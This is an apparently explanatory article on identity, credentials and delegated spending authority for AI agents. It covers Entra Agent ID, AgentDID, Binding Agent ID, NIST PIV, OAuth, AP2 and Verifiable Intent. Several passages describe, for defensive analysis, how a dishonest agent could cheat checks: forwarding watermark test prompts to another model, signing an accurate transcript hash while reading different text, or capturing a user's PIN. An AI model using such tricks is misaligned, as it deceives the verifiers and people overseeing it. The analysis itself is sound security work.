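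Microsoft offers separate access policies for agents that act on behalf of a user and agents that act on their own. The agency could let the travel agent read an employee's calendar only while it is working for that employee, and limit the agent that checks fares every night to a price database. Another policy blocks sign-ins from agents that Microsoft's security tools rate as high-risk. Agents get access through versions of OAuth that Microsoft has adapted for them.

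| | Verified ID | Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|
| Usual subject | A person | An AI agent |
| Who issues | Any organisation that uses the service | The organisation that runs the directory |
| What the other party receives | Signed claims and proof of the holder's key | An access token |
| Who can verify | Anyone who knows and trusts the issuer's DID | Services set up to accept tokens from that directory |
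| Use outside one organisation | The main purpose | Possible only where the other organisation accepts the directory's tokens |

Agent ID also supports agents that run elsewhere, such as on Amazon's or Google's cloud or in the automation tool n8n. The agency can therefore manage an agent on Amazon's servers, but this does not ensure that an airline will recognise it. In the travel example, the agent could use Agent ID to enter the agency's booking system, while the employee uses Verified ID to prove the fare entitlement to the airline. An agent identity that held a Verified ID credential would combine the two, but Microsoft's list of Agent ID capabilities includes no way to do this.

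### AgentDID

Researchers have designed systems that issue verifiable credentials to agents directly. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a DID on a blockchain. The agent's controller creates an administrative key for changing the DID document and an operational key for everyday signing. Someone who steals the operational key can pose as the agent but can't lock out its controller.

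Issuers then sign credentials about the agent's origin and model, its tools and abilities, and its compliance with regulations. One sample credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a collection of tests for agents, with separate scores for planning and tool use and a link to the full report. The issuer runs the tests itself and tries each tool the agent declares.

#### Checking a claim about the model

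Xu and colleagues use a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model generates, to check which model an agent uses. The model's developer embeds the pattern with a secret parameter and publishes another parameter for detecting it. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and accepts the agent's claim about its model if it detects the watermark in the answer.

The test shows that the watermarked model wrote the answer, but not that the agent uses this model for its work. An agent that runs a cheaper model could forward the test prompt to the watermarked model and return its reply. A new prompt prevents the agent from reusing an old answer but doesn't prevent forwarding. The operator could also pass the test honestly and switch models the next day, since AgentDID treats the model as a stable attribute and doesn't check it again at each interaction.

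Models that anyone can download pose a further problem, because people who run one on their own computers would need the secret parameter to watermark its output, and could then put the same watermark on text from other models. Xu and colleagues cite locally run models such as Llama as a reason for decentralized agent identities, but the watermark test is least suitable for these models.

#### Checking the agent's current state

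Credentials go out of date, so AgentDID adds two live checks. In the readiness probe, the agent might have to use particular tools to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash before a deadline. This is reasonable evidence that the agent is online and its tools work. The context check is meant to show that the agent still has the whole conversation. Both parties hash their records of it, and the agent signs its hash so the other party can compare the two.

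Xu and colleagues argue that an agent whose context differs from the verifier's can pass only by forging a signature or finding two texts with the same hash. This seems wrong for a dishonest agent, which has its own signing key and doesn't need to forge anything. It can save an accurate transcript, sign the transcript's hash, and give its model different text to read. The check should catch accidental memory loss but offers little protection against deception.

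The team tested AgentDID on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Delays were in the range of seconds, which is acceptable when buying a ticket but slow for an agent that contacts dozens of services in a row. Blockchain fees would be less than a dollar. The security argument assumes that issuers do their job correctly, so it doesn't show how often they would accept a false claim about a model.

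### Binding Agent ID

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent's program part of its identity, so verifiers don't need an issuer to vouch for it. The agent's identifier combines a cryptographic fingerprint of its code, a hash of its configuration, the identifier of its user and a name. Users prove to an approved institution that they are real people, then register their agents on a blockchain without publishing their own identities.

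The agent runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that a particular program ran correctly without revealing the program's private data. The proof for each step includes a check of the previous step's proof, so nobody can remove or reorder steps unnoticed. The user also signs a verifiable credential that sets out the task, the permissions and how long they last. Here the user is the issuer and the agent is the holder.

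#### The face match

Before acting, the agent is supposed to confirm that its owner is operating it. Software converts a camera image of the operator's face into a list of 128 numbers and compares that list with a stored one. The virtual machine proves that the two lists are similar enough without revealing either.

The formula that Lin and colleagues give for this proof does not verify where the numbers came from. The owner's stored list is in the agent's configuration, so someone who copied the configuration could submit that list twice and get a perfect match without a camera. To prevent this, the proof would also need evidence from trusted camera hardware. Face Check at least includes a test for a live person, though the airline has to trust Microsoft to carry it out.

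#### Cost

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. In tests, registering a user took 390,325 units and registering an agent took 507,763, while updating or removing an agent took about 125,000. If a unit costs a hundred-millionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency, registering one agent costs about 0.005 ether and registering a thousand separately costs about 5 ether. The cost per agent might be reasonable for a long-lived assistant, but not for one that exists for ten minutes.

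Lin and colleagues report that a verifier can check a proof in milliseconds. Producing one generally takes far longer, and the agent has to produce a new one at every step of a conversation.

#### The model behind the program

The fingerprint covers the agent's program, but that program may query a language model on another company's servers. Lin and colleagues use zkTLS to prove that an answer came over an encrypted connection from a particular server, such as OpenAI's. This prevents the operator from inventing answers, but it doesn't show which model produced them. If the company replaces the model, the agent's identifier stays the same.

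The company that runs the model is probably the best issuer for a claim about it because the company has the records, just as the agency does for a claim about employment. The company could sign the model's name and version together with each answer, which would also reveal a later switch to another model. The airline would have to trust the company, but the company would know which model it was running, whereas an outside issuer has to infer this from a test that the agent may be able to cheat.

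## A vetted identity: the NIST PIV card

The agency can vouch for the employee's fare entitlement because it already knows who the employee is. US federal agencies establish identity through Personal Identity Verification (PIV), a programme for vetting people and for issuing and withdrawing their smart cards. It began with Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12, which President George W. Bush signed on 27 August 2004. The directive called for identification that is issued on sound criteria, resists fraud and counterfeiting, can be checked quickly by computer, and comes only from accredited issuers.

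The current standard is NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (2022), or FIPS 201-3. It covers employees and contractors who enter government buildings or log in to government systems, except national security systems. It does not cover authorization.

### How an employee gets a card

An authorized official must request the card. The employee then appears in person with two original identity documents, such as a passport and a birth certificate, and trained staff check that the documents are genuine. Someone who works far from an issuing office can instead use a station where a trained operator supervises the whole session by video.

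If the employee has no earlier background investigation on file, the agency takes a full set of fingerprints for the FBI to compare with its records. Every applicant also provides two fingerprints and a photograph for the card itself. The minimum background check is a Tier 1 investigation. The agency may issue the card before the investigation is complete, but only after a favourable result from the FBI's criminal history check.

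When the employee collects the card, the agency compares their fingerprints or face with the enrolment data, so nobody else can take the employee's place between the checks and the handover. NIST also requires agencies to divide the work so that a corrupt official can't issue a card without an accomplice. The card is valid for at most six years.

### Keys, certificates and the PIN

The card has a chip that stores private keys and does the signing itself.

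| Key | Use | PIN | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIV authentication | Signing in to computer systems | Once, to unlock the card | None, because the card generates the key and can't export it |
| Card authentication | Showing that the card is genuine, often at a door | Never | The issuer may load the key, but the card can't export it |
| Digital signature | Signing documents | For every signature | None, as for the authentication key |
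| Key management | Setting up encryption | Once, to unlock the card | The issuer's key recovery system keeps one |

The last two keys are mandatory only for employees with a government email account. Each key has its own certificate. The PIN has at least six digits, and the card locks after ten wrong attempts in a row, or fewer if the agency prefers. The card checks the PIN itself, so the travel system never needs to receive it.

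The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the U.S. Federal PKI Common Policy Framework* (2025) sets the rules for the certificates. Public key infrastructure (PKI) is the system of authorities that issue and revoke certificates. The policy classifies the card authentication certificate as a device certificate and forbids treating it as proof of who is holding the card, so every PIV card already contains one credential that identifies a thing rather than a person.

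### Signing in to the travel system

The employee puts the card in a reader and opens the travel system. The sign-in then takes seven steps:

1. The system reads the PIV authentication certificate from the card.
2. It checks the certificate path. The agency's certification authority signed the employee's certificate, and another authority vouches for that one, up to the Federal Common Policy CA, which the system already trusts.
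3. It checks that the certificate hasn't expired, and asks the issuer's status service or consults its published list to see whether the issuer has revoked it.
4. The employee enters the PIN, which unlocks the card.
5. The system sends a random challenge, and the card signs it with the authentication key.
6. The system verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate.
7. It takes a unique identifier from the certificate and looks up what that person may do.

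With the path check, the travel system doesn't need every agency's keys in advance. The revocation check matters because a card can go missing years before it expires. NIST gives agencies 18 hours from notification to complete the normal revocation procedure for a lost or stolen card.

A successful sign-in proves that the card issued to this employee signed the challenge after somebody entered the PIN. A colleague who has the card and knows the PIN could also sign in. At a local workstation, the agency can add a fingerprint comparison to make this harder.

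### Derived credentials and federation

Many phones have no card reader, so an employee can use the card to obtain a derived PIV credential, which is stored on another device. Only the agency that manages the employee's PIV account may add one, and it must try to notify the employee promptly through a channel where an attacker couldn't easily erase the notice. If the agency terminates the card because the employee has left, it must also invalidate every derived credential.

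Federation lets employees use their PIV identity on systems that don't read the card. The employee signs in to an identity provider, usually run by their own agency, and the provider sends the other system a short-lived message called an assertion. NIST recommends that agencies use federation to accept each other's employees. The assertion can be limited to the details the other system needs, and its identifier for the employee stays the same when the card is replaced. One login can produce assertions for many systems, which saves the employee from signing in to each one separately but also lets anyone who takes over the session reach those systems.

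### Assurance levels

How far a system can rely on such a login depends on how carefully the person was checked at enrolment and at sign-in, and how carefully the result was passed on. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4; Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate scale for each of these three steps.

| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) | Federation (FAL) |
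|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the applicant's details against credible sources and links them to the applicant | Proof of control of an authenticator, with one factor or more | Protects against forged assertions |
| 2 | Requires more evidence and stricter checks | Two different factors | Also protects against someone injecting an assertion into a login |
| 3 | Adds an attended session on site with a trained official, and at least one biometric | A phishing-resistant key that can't be exported, plus a PIN, biometric or password | Also protects against a compromised identity provider |

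An agency chooses assurance levels according to the harm that an intruder could do. PIV enrolment meets IAL3. It requires less documentary evidence than that level normally does, but NIST accepts the background investigation as compensation. A sign-in with the authentication key and PIN meets AAL3. The card authentication key, which needs no PIN, reaches only AAL1 over a network. Derived credentials must meet AAL2 or AAL3. A synced passkey also resists phishing but can't meet AAL3, because its private key can leave the device.

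None of these ratings applies to an agent. Temoshok and colleagues state that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to APIs (the interfaces programs use to call a service) on behalf of subjects. The travel agent accesses an API on the employee's behalf when it calls the booking system.

The omission is deliberate. According to NIST's *Change Log*, NIST gave the previous revision, from 2017, its present title partly so that later revisions could cover devices and machine-to-machine authentication. The July 2025 revision still leaves them out. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote it, says that non-human identities may be the next great challenge and that multifactor authentication is vastly different for a machine.

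An employee carries the PIV card and remembers the PIN, so a thief has to obtain them in different ways. An agent could keep its key in secure hardware, which would satisfy one requirement of AAL3. But if the agent's software also stores the PIN, an intruder who controls that software can use both the key and the PIN, so the PIN adds little protection.

### Why an agent can't hold a PIV credential

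The simplest obstacle is legal. The 2004 directive covers employees and contractors, and the Federal PKI Policy Authority restricts PIV authentication certificates to human subscribers. The government could change both rules, but an agent would still have trouble meeting their purpose.

**An agent has no body to enrol.** Biometrics allow the agency to confirm that the person it investigated is the one who receives the card and the one who later asks for a new PIN. The standard makes allowances for people whose fingerprints staff can't record, but it still assumes that a person is present. An agent has no trait comparable to a fingerprint or a face. A hash of its files identifies a configuration, but every copy has the same hash, and correcting a typing error in the instructions changes the hash. The choice of fingerprints and a photograph is a US rule, but any organisation that enrols agents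 will have this problem.

**An agent has no background to investigate.** The Tier 1 investigation is a US requirement, and the government also offers a card without it, the PIV-Interoperable (PIV-I) card. The requirements for that card's authentication certificate are otherwise the same. An agency could investigate an agent's developer and test the agent, but the findings might not stay true for long. A check on an employee stays useful because the employee is still the same person a month later, whereas a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, and the old model's record may reveal little about the new one. Unlike an agent, an employee who misuses a card also risks dismissal or prosecution.

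**It has no single device.** This is the weakest of the objections. Derived credentials already let one employee use several devices, and a server's secure hardware can protect a key much as a card does. But while an employee who loses a card will usually notice and report it, someone other than the agent has to notice if an attacker takes over the server that runs it.

**An agent can be copied.** PIV forbids duplicate credentials, and secure hardware can enforce that rule for an agent's key as well. But PIV also relies implicitly on the fact that nobody can duplicate the employee. Copies of an agent can share a hardware key, and one vetted identity would then cover them all. If the agency gave each copy its own key, it would have to decide whether its checks on the first copy also count for the second, and for how long.

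### Three workarounds

#### The agent uses a session opened with the card

The employee signs in with the card and PIN, leaves the card in the reader and lets the agent work in the browser. The agent is then impersonating the employee, because the travel system records an AAL3 sign-in and attributes everything that follows to the employee.

The agent may also be able to access agency systems other than the travel system. NIST allows the authentication key to work repeatedly after a single PIN entry, so while the card is unlocked, software on the employee's computer can probably use it to answer challenges from those systems without the employee doing anything. Removing the card prevents new signatures, though sessions already open may continue.

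The rule for the digital signature key is stricter and requires the employee to authenticate to the card for each signature. An agency that wants evidence of consent to a purchase should ask for a signature on the order with this key, because a new sign-in may involve no action by the employee.

Even this protection depends on the computer's security. Card readers for building access must have a built-in PIN pad, but employees logging in to a computer may type the PIN on a separate keyboard. NIST acknowledges that malicious code could interfere with PIN entry. An agent that controls the whole computer might capture the PIN and supply it for each signature. Signing on a machine that the agent can't reach would prevent this.

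#### The agent uses a derived credential

The employee could instead use the card to create a derived credential on the computer where the agent runs. The agent could then sign in overnight with the card locked in a drawer.

This has some advantages over an open session. The agency knows that the credential exists, can withdraw it without replacing the card, and must invalidate it when the employee leaves. If the employee didn't request the credential, the notification should alert them.

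But the credential still represents the employee, so the travel system can't tell that an agent is using it. The agency can't solve this by issuing the credential in the agent's name, because the Federal PKI Policy Authority limits derived PIV authentication certificates to people. A derived credential would make it easier to stop the agent from impersonating the employee, but it would also make it easier for the impersonation to continue for months.

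#### The software gets its own certificate

Federal policy does allow certificates for software. The Federal PKI Policy Authority defines a "device" as a non-person entity, which can be hardware or a software application. To hold a certificate, the device must be operated by or on behalf of a federal agency. Separate policies cover keys stored in software and keys stored in certified hardware. The travel agent could qualify under either policy if the agency or its contractor runs it.

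A human sponsor takes responsibility for the device. An August 2012 amendment listed by the Federal PKI Policy Authority lets the sponsor delegate these duties to an authorized administrator if the sponsor is far from the device or lacks the necessary administrator rights. This division would suit an AI agent, because the person who knows what the agent should do may not be the person who can replace its key. For an agent that books trips, these might be a travel manager and an engineer.

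Of the three workarounds, this is the only one that lets the travel system distinguish the agent from the employee. The system can check the agent's certificate up to the same federal root and check for revocation the same way. However, the certificate does not show that the employee asked for the trip, and the sponsor, who is responsible for the software, may not know about the booking. The travel system therefore needs separate evidence of the employee's permission.

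The policy already has an arrangement for people that comes closer to delegation. Someone with a unique office, such as the Secretary of Commerce, can authorize others to sign documents on behalf of that office. Each delegate has a separate key and a certificate that names the office and contains an identifier that leads to the delegate. A similar certificate for an agent could name both the employee and the agent. At present, only people can have these certificates, which may not be used to sign in.

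The number of agents is another difficulty. Obtaining a certificate can be worth a sponsor's time for a server that runs for years, but probably not for each short-lived agent. An agency could issue short-lived certificates automatically from its own certification authority, which it can run for local purposes outside the federal system, but other agencies would have no federal path for checking them. NIST's own project on agent identity would combine its digital identity guidelines with SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The project would focus on organisations that can see and control the agents in their own systems.

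Device certificates have not given the government a common way to identify agents. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said in August 2026 that no unified system for non-human users exists across agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Agencies can share a certificate policy, which governs how authorities issue keys, and still lack a shared record of agents and their permissions. Cossa's office is developing an identity service and planned to begin pilots in autumn 2026. The planned service includes a "digital birth certificate" for agents, which could usefully record who created an agent and with which model, but would need an update each time the agent changed.

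### PIV practices that suit agents

**A responsible person.** PIV requires an authorized request for each card and at least two people to issue it. For agents, one person could sponsor the request and another could approve it, so a developer couldn't give their own agent access to the travel system. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID also has sponsors. If an agent runs as a thousand instances, the two people could approve the configuration once and let software issue a separate key to each instance.

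**Prompt termination.** NIST lists events that lead to a card's termination, including resignation, a contractor's change of position and an unfavourable investigation. An agency could write a similar list for agents, including the end of the task, the departure of the sponsor and an unapproved change of model. The rule that terminating a card also terminates its derived credentials would work well for an agent's many keys. The 18-hour limit would be too long for an agent, which could make 1,080 bookings in that time at one a minute. Even for people, NIST calls for emergency procedures where 18 hours is too long. Getting every outside service to act on a revocation is a separate problem.

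A PIV issuer must be assessed, accredited and then monitored, and a senior official must approve its process in writing. The Federal PKI Policy Authority also reviews audits of the authorities that issue the certificates. With Verified ID, the airline has to judge each issuer for itself. An accreditation scheme for agent credentials could set minimum checks on the operator, configuration and key protection. It would not guarantee good results, and NIST warns that following the PIV standard doesn't make a system secure.

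PIV issuers should keep an enrolment log of who carried out each step, when and where, and what data they collected. For an AI agent, the log could record the model version, instructions, tools and approver. If the agent later made a bad booking, an investigator could compare it with the one the agency approved.

PIV's biometrics and PIN have no useful equivalent for an agent, and its long validity periods would be dangerous for one. Fingerprints and photographs can stay on file for up to 12 years, and an employee who moves to another agency can often get a new card without repeating the identity checks. This works because the employee is still the same person. An agent's credential should expire when its task ends, and a new model or new tools should require a new approval.

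## Delegated authority and chains of agents

A device certificate can identify the agency's software to the travel system, but it isn't evidence of the employee's permission. Neither is an ordinary digital signature or passkey sign-in. An issuer can write a permission into a Verified ID credential, but it has to invent the wording.

None of the four defines a standard way for a person to authorize a particular agent to do particular things within limits. Such an authorization would have to identify the person and the agent, list the permitted actions, set limits such as a maximum price and an end time, and state whether the agent may pass any of its authority to another agent. Every service that receives it would also have to interpret it the same way.

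### An OAuth token for the airline purchase

OAuth 2.0 supplies most of this when one agent uses one service. The airline runs an authorization server, which issues access tokens, and a booking service, which accepts them. Once the employee approves the agent's request, the agent receives a token and attaches it to each call to the booking service.

A basic token lists scopes, which are short labels such as `flights.search` and `flights.book`. The label `flights.book` permits a $4,000 seat as readily as a $400 one. Extensions to OAuth make the token more precise. With token exchange, which Jones and colleagues specify, the agent can present the employee's token together with its own credential and receive a new token that names the two separately. Rich Authorization Requests replace the label with a structured description of the permitted action, and DPoP ties the token to the agent's private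 key. For the Denver ticket, the result could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "sub": "employee-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-83" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_booking",
    "actions": ["search", "book"],
    "destination": "DEN",
    "seats": 1,
    "max_price": { "amount": "400.00", "currency": "USD" }
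  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "[hash of the agent's public key]" },
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472900
}
```

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss`, `aud` | The authorization server that issued the token, and the only service that should accept it |
| `sub` | The employee, whose rights the agent is using |
| `act` | The agent, as the party now acting |
| `authorization_details` | The permitted actions and their limits |
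| `cnf` | The key that the agent must use to prove possession |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, here 15 minutes apart |

The booking service checks the authorization server's signature, the audience and the expiry time. It then checks the agent's fresh DPoP signature over the method and address of this request, and compares the price with the limit.

The token is the airline's record of what the employee approved, because it was signed by the airline's server and not by the employee. It permits the agent to buy one seat but doesn't record whether the agent has already bought it, so the booking service has to track that. The airline also had to define the `flight_booking` format itself. Rich Authorization Requests let each service define its own types, so a hotel may describe a price limit quite differently.

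An agent that watches fares overnight may need approval when the employee has no browser open. Otsuka and colleagues point to Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the agent contacts the authorization server directly and the server sends a prompt to the employee's phone. The agent receives its token once the employee approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with autonomous agents, because a person has to answer every prompt. CIBA should still be able to handle a few purchases a day.

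They also describe token vaults, separate programs that keep the credentials and give the agent only a reference. The vault either calls the service itself or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call. If the agent is tricked into revealing everything it holds, the only credentials it can expose are the reference and any short-lived token.

### The Identity Assertion grant

An agency may not want its employees to approve every connection one by one, and may prefer to decide for itself which services an agent can reach. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe a method that uses the agency's existing single sign-on. Suppose the agency has a contract with a booking company that already accepts the agency's logins:

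1. The employee signs in to the travel agent's software through the agency's identity provider, and the software receives a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The software sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the booking company.
3. If the agency's rules allow it, the identity provider returns a signed grant addressed to the booking company.
4. The booking company's authorization server checks the grant and issues an access token.

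The agency can see the connection and refuse it, and the employee doesn't have to click through another approval page. But the approval then comes from the agency, and no step records what the employee wanted from this trip. The method also works only if the booking company already trusts the agency's identity provider, so it doesn't help with an airline the agency has never dealt with. The version Parecki and colleagues published on 21 May 2026 was still an IETF working-group draft.

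### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

MCP, the protocol for connecting AI applications to tools, uses OAuth when the MCP server is on the web. The MCP server takes the place of the booking service, and the agent's software needs a token to call it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, MCP follows OAuth 2.1, a stricter version that bans two older ways of getting a token, one of which has users type their password into the application. It also requires Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). With PKCE, the application sends a hash of a new secret at the start of the login and reveals the secret at the end, so a thief who intercepts the login's one-time code can't exchange it for a token.

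These rules control who may use the server but do much less to control what happens inside it. Otsuka and colleagues object that an agent that has signed in gains access to every tool the server offers. This slightly overstates the problem, because a developer can require a separate scope for the booking tool, but nothing ensures that developers do so. They also object that a tool call contains no reference to the consent behind it, which seems more serious. If the server books the wrong flight, its log may include the call but not the employee's request that led to it.

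The MCP server also needs its own credential to reach the airline's systems. Skverer's survey suggests that this is usually a static key. The employee's limited token may therefore go no further than the MCP server, which may then use an unlimited API key to access those systems.

### AP2: signed purchase mandates

An access token from the airline does little to help the employee's bank decide whether to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, gives both the merchant and the payment companies signed statements of what the employee approved. In version 0.2, Google added support for purchases made with no human present.

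AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker, including the one in the buyer's own agent. The employee must consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter. Ordinary code must also carry out every check.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. It goes to the payment processor, sometimes to the card network, and to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details (perhaps a bank or digital wallet).

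When the employee is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The airline draws up an order, such as one seat on the 9:15 flight to Denver for $380, and signs it.
2. The trusted surface shows the employee the order and the card. Once the employee approves, it produces a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, both containing a hash of the signed order.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment credential for this order.
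4. The agent sends the checkout mandate and the payment credential to the airline. The airline checks that the hash matches its order and takes the payment through its processor.
5. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

This adds little if the employee could have paid on the airline's website, and AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout can often replace it. The mandates are more useful when the employee is asleep or in a meeting.

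#### Purchases with no human present

The employee can approve "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as one seat to Denver from airline.example for at most $400, and contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it gets a signed order from the airline and signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. It then sends the open and closed mandates together.

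| Document | Who signs | Who checks | What they verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The airline | The airline, when the mandate comes back | That this is the order it offered |
| Open mandates | The employee's wallet or the agent's provider | The airline and the payment companies | The signature, the expiry time and the agent's key |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | The airline | That the order matches the hash and is within the limits |
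| Closed payment mandate | The agent | The credential provider, processor and, where involved, the network | That the amount, payee and card are within the limits and belong to this order |

A verifier has to refuse a mandate that contains a kind of limit it doesn't recognise. Otherwise, an airline could ignore an unfamiliar "refundable tickets only" condition and sell the employee the wrong ticket. Unlike the plain JWTs in Verified ID, the mandates use a format that lets the agent reveal some limits and hide others. If the employee has approved three airlines, each needs to see only its own name.

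#### Who signs for the employee

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two ways of producing the employee's approval. In one, an issuer the airline trusts has already given the employee's wallet a credential, and the wallet signs the mandate with the credential's key. In the other, the agent's provider shows the employee the limits and then signs the mandate with its own key.

The provider's signature is easier to set up but is weaker evidence. If the employee later denies approving the purchase, the airline can prove only that the provider vouched for the approval. AP2 requires the provider to deny the agent access to its signing key, because an agent that could use the key could write its own limits.

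AP2 describes the mandates and receipts together as a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction". They should establish what the parties signed, but they can't determine who pays for a mistake, and AP2 leaves dispute resolution out of scope.

#### A conflict with deterministic signatures

AP2 tells merchants to sign orders with an algorithm such as ECDSA, not a deterministic one such as Ed25519. The payment mandate carries the order's hash to companies that don't need to know what the employee bought. If identical orders always had identical signatures, one of those companies could ask the airline to sign some likely orders and look for a matching hash. Ordinary ECDSA prevents this because each signature uses a new random number.

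An airline that uses deterministic ECDSA, perhaps because it runs cloned servers, would need to put a random value in the order itself. AP2's documentation requires this for any signature without enough randomness.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar design with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) arranges the evidence in up to three layers, where each layer names the key that must sign the next:

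| Layer | Who signs | Content | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, the last digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | 1 year |
| 2, user present | The user's device | The final order and payment | 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final order, for the merchant | 5 minutes |

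The agent signs the two parts of the third layer separately, so the merchant and the network each receive only what they need. Both parts contain the same hash of the order, which lets investigators match them later.

The user's device signs the second layer, which gives stronger evidence of consent than a signature from the agent's provider. The lifetimes are less convincing, because a grant that ends at 18:00 today falls outside the range for absent users, whereas AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. Mastercard also distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions such as brand or colour, which only provide context. An agent could therefore satisfy every enforceable limit and still buy something the user doesn't want, such as a flight with two changes and an overnight wait.

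Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says that AP2 defines and communicates consent and Verifiable Intent proves it. These roles overlap, because AP2's mandates are themselves signed evidence. The overlap is a good reason to develop the two in one place.

#### Current status

Both designs may still change as the FIDO Alliance's payments group develops them. Verifiable Intent was a version 0.1 draft in April 2026. Fintech News Singapore reported that Mastercard planned to build it into its Agent Pay platform. McConvey (2026) reported in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* that the FIDO Alliance, Visa, Mastercard and the card-standards body EMVCo were still working on frameworks for agents in September.

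Until there is a common standard, a shop that wants to accept agents has to design much of the delegation itself. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a test website with its own delegation system. The user chooses a trust level for an agent, and an authorization server creates a session key for it. A high-trust agent must authenticate again after two hours, and a low-trust agent after five minutes. The website rejects requests for data outside the limits the user has set.

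The agent authenticates to the website by computing a code from the session key and a random number. The website holds the same key and could compute the code itself, so the code is adequate for controlling access but poor evidence in a dispute over a purchase.

### A $600 trip budget

Suppose the employee lets the travel agent spend up to $600 on a flight and a hotel before 18:00. The travel agent hands the hotel search to a second agent and lets it spend up to $200 on hotels before 17:00.

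The usual rule for such chains is scope attenuation, or narrowing: an agent may pass on only authority that it has. If a grant permits a set of purchases P, up to an amount m, until a time t, then a sub-grant with P′, m′ and t′ passes only if

P′ ⊆ P, m′ ≤ m and t′ ≤ t

where ⊆ means that P′ contains nothing outside P.

| Sub-grant | Purchases | Amount | End time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to a hotel agent until 17:00 | Hotel is included | 200 ≤ 600 | 17:00 is before 18:00 | Passes |
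| $700 to a hotel agent until 17:00 | Hotel is included | 700 > 600 | 17:00 is before 18:00 | Fails |
| $400 to a flight agent until 17:00 | Flight is included | 400 ≤ 600 | 17:00 is before 18:00 | Passes |
| $400 to a hotel agent until 17:00 | Hotel is included | 400 ≤ 600 | 17:00 is before 18:00 | Passes |

The last two sub-grants are each valid, but if the travel agent issues both, the two agents can spend $800 between them. The travel agent still holds its own $600 grant, so the three could spend $1,400 in total. The airline and the hotel can't detect this, because each sees only the chain for its own booking, and both chains are valid.

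#### Keeping a shared account

The travel agent could divide the money in advance, with $400 for the flight and $200 for the hotel, and keep nothing for itself. The sub-agents then can't overspend, but someone still has to check the division, because a prompt injection may have misled the travel agent. Also, if the flight costs only $250, the hotel agent can't use the $150 left over.

A shared account is more flexible. Each booking has to reserve money before it goes ahead. If the flight agent reserves $380 of a $600 balance, only $220 is left, so a request for a $230 room fails. The balance check and the deduction must happen as one step. Otherwise two servers could both read a balance of $600 and each approve one booking, letting the agents spend $610.

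Lost replies are a harder problem. Suppose the connection fails after the hotel agent sends a booking but before the hotel answers. If the account releases the reserved money, the agents may spend it twice. If the agent sends the booking again, the employee may pay for two rooms. The account should hold the money until the outcome is known, and each attempt at the same booking should carry the same identifier so the hotel can recognise a repeat. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) likewise argues that a signed token alone can't enforce a budget across several copies of a service or make retries safe.

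The company behind the payment card is well placed to keep the record of spending if both bookings use the same card. AP2's budget limit works this way. The verifier adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under the mandate and refuses the payment if the total exceeds the budget.

AP2's current documentation defines a payment range in cents but gives an example in dollars, and it doesn't specify a unit for budgets. A verifier that uses cents would read a budget of 600 as $6. The limit on what an agent may buy is also awkward for trips, because an itemised list has to fit into one order. An employee booking a flight and a hotel room from separate companies would seem to need two checkout mandates.

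AP2 also relies on the agent not to use one open mandate for several orders. The agent must not submit another order until it receives a signed rejection of the previous one. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The documentation assigns the agent's duty to its "non-deterministic portion", which would be the language model that AP2 treats as a potential attacker. It probably should have named the ordinary code around the model instead. Either way, a bank that wants to prevent double spending should do its own check.

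### Proposals for longer chains

AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A, Google's protocol for agents to find and message each other, leaves authorization to other protocols. There are several proposals to fill this gap.

#### Nested actors

OAuth token exchange already has a way to record a chain. After the travel agent passes work to the hotel agent, a token could contain:

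```
"sub": "employee-4471",
"act": {
  "sub": "hotel-agent-12",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-83" }
}
```

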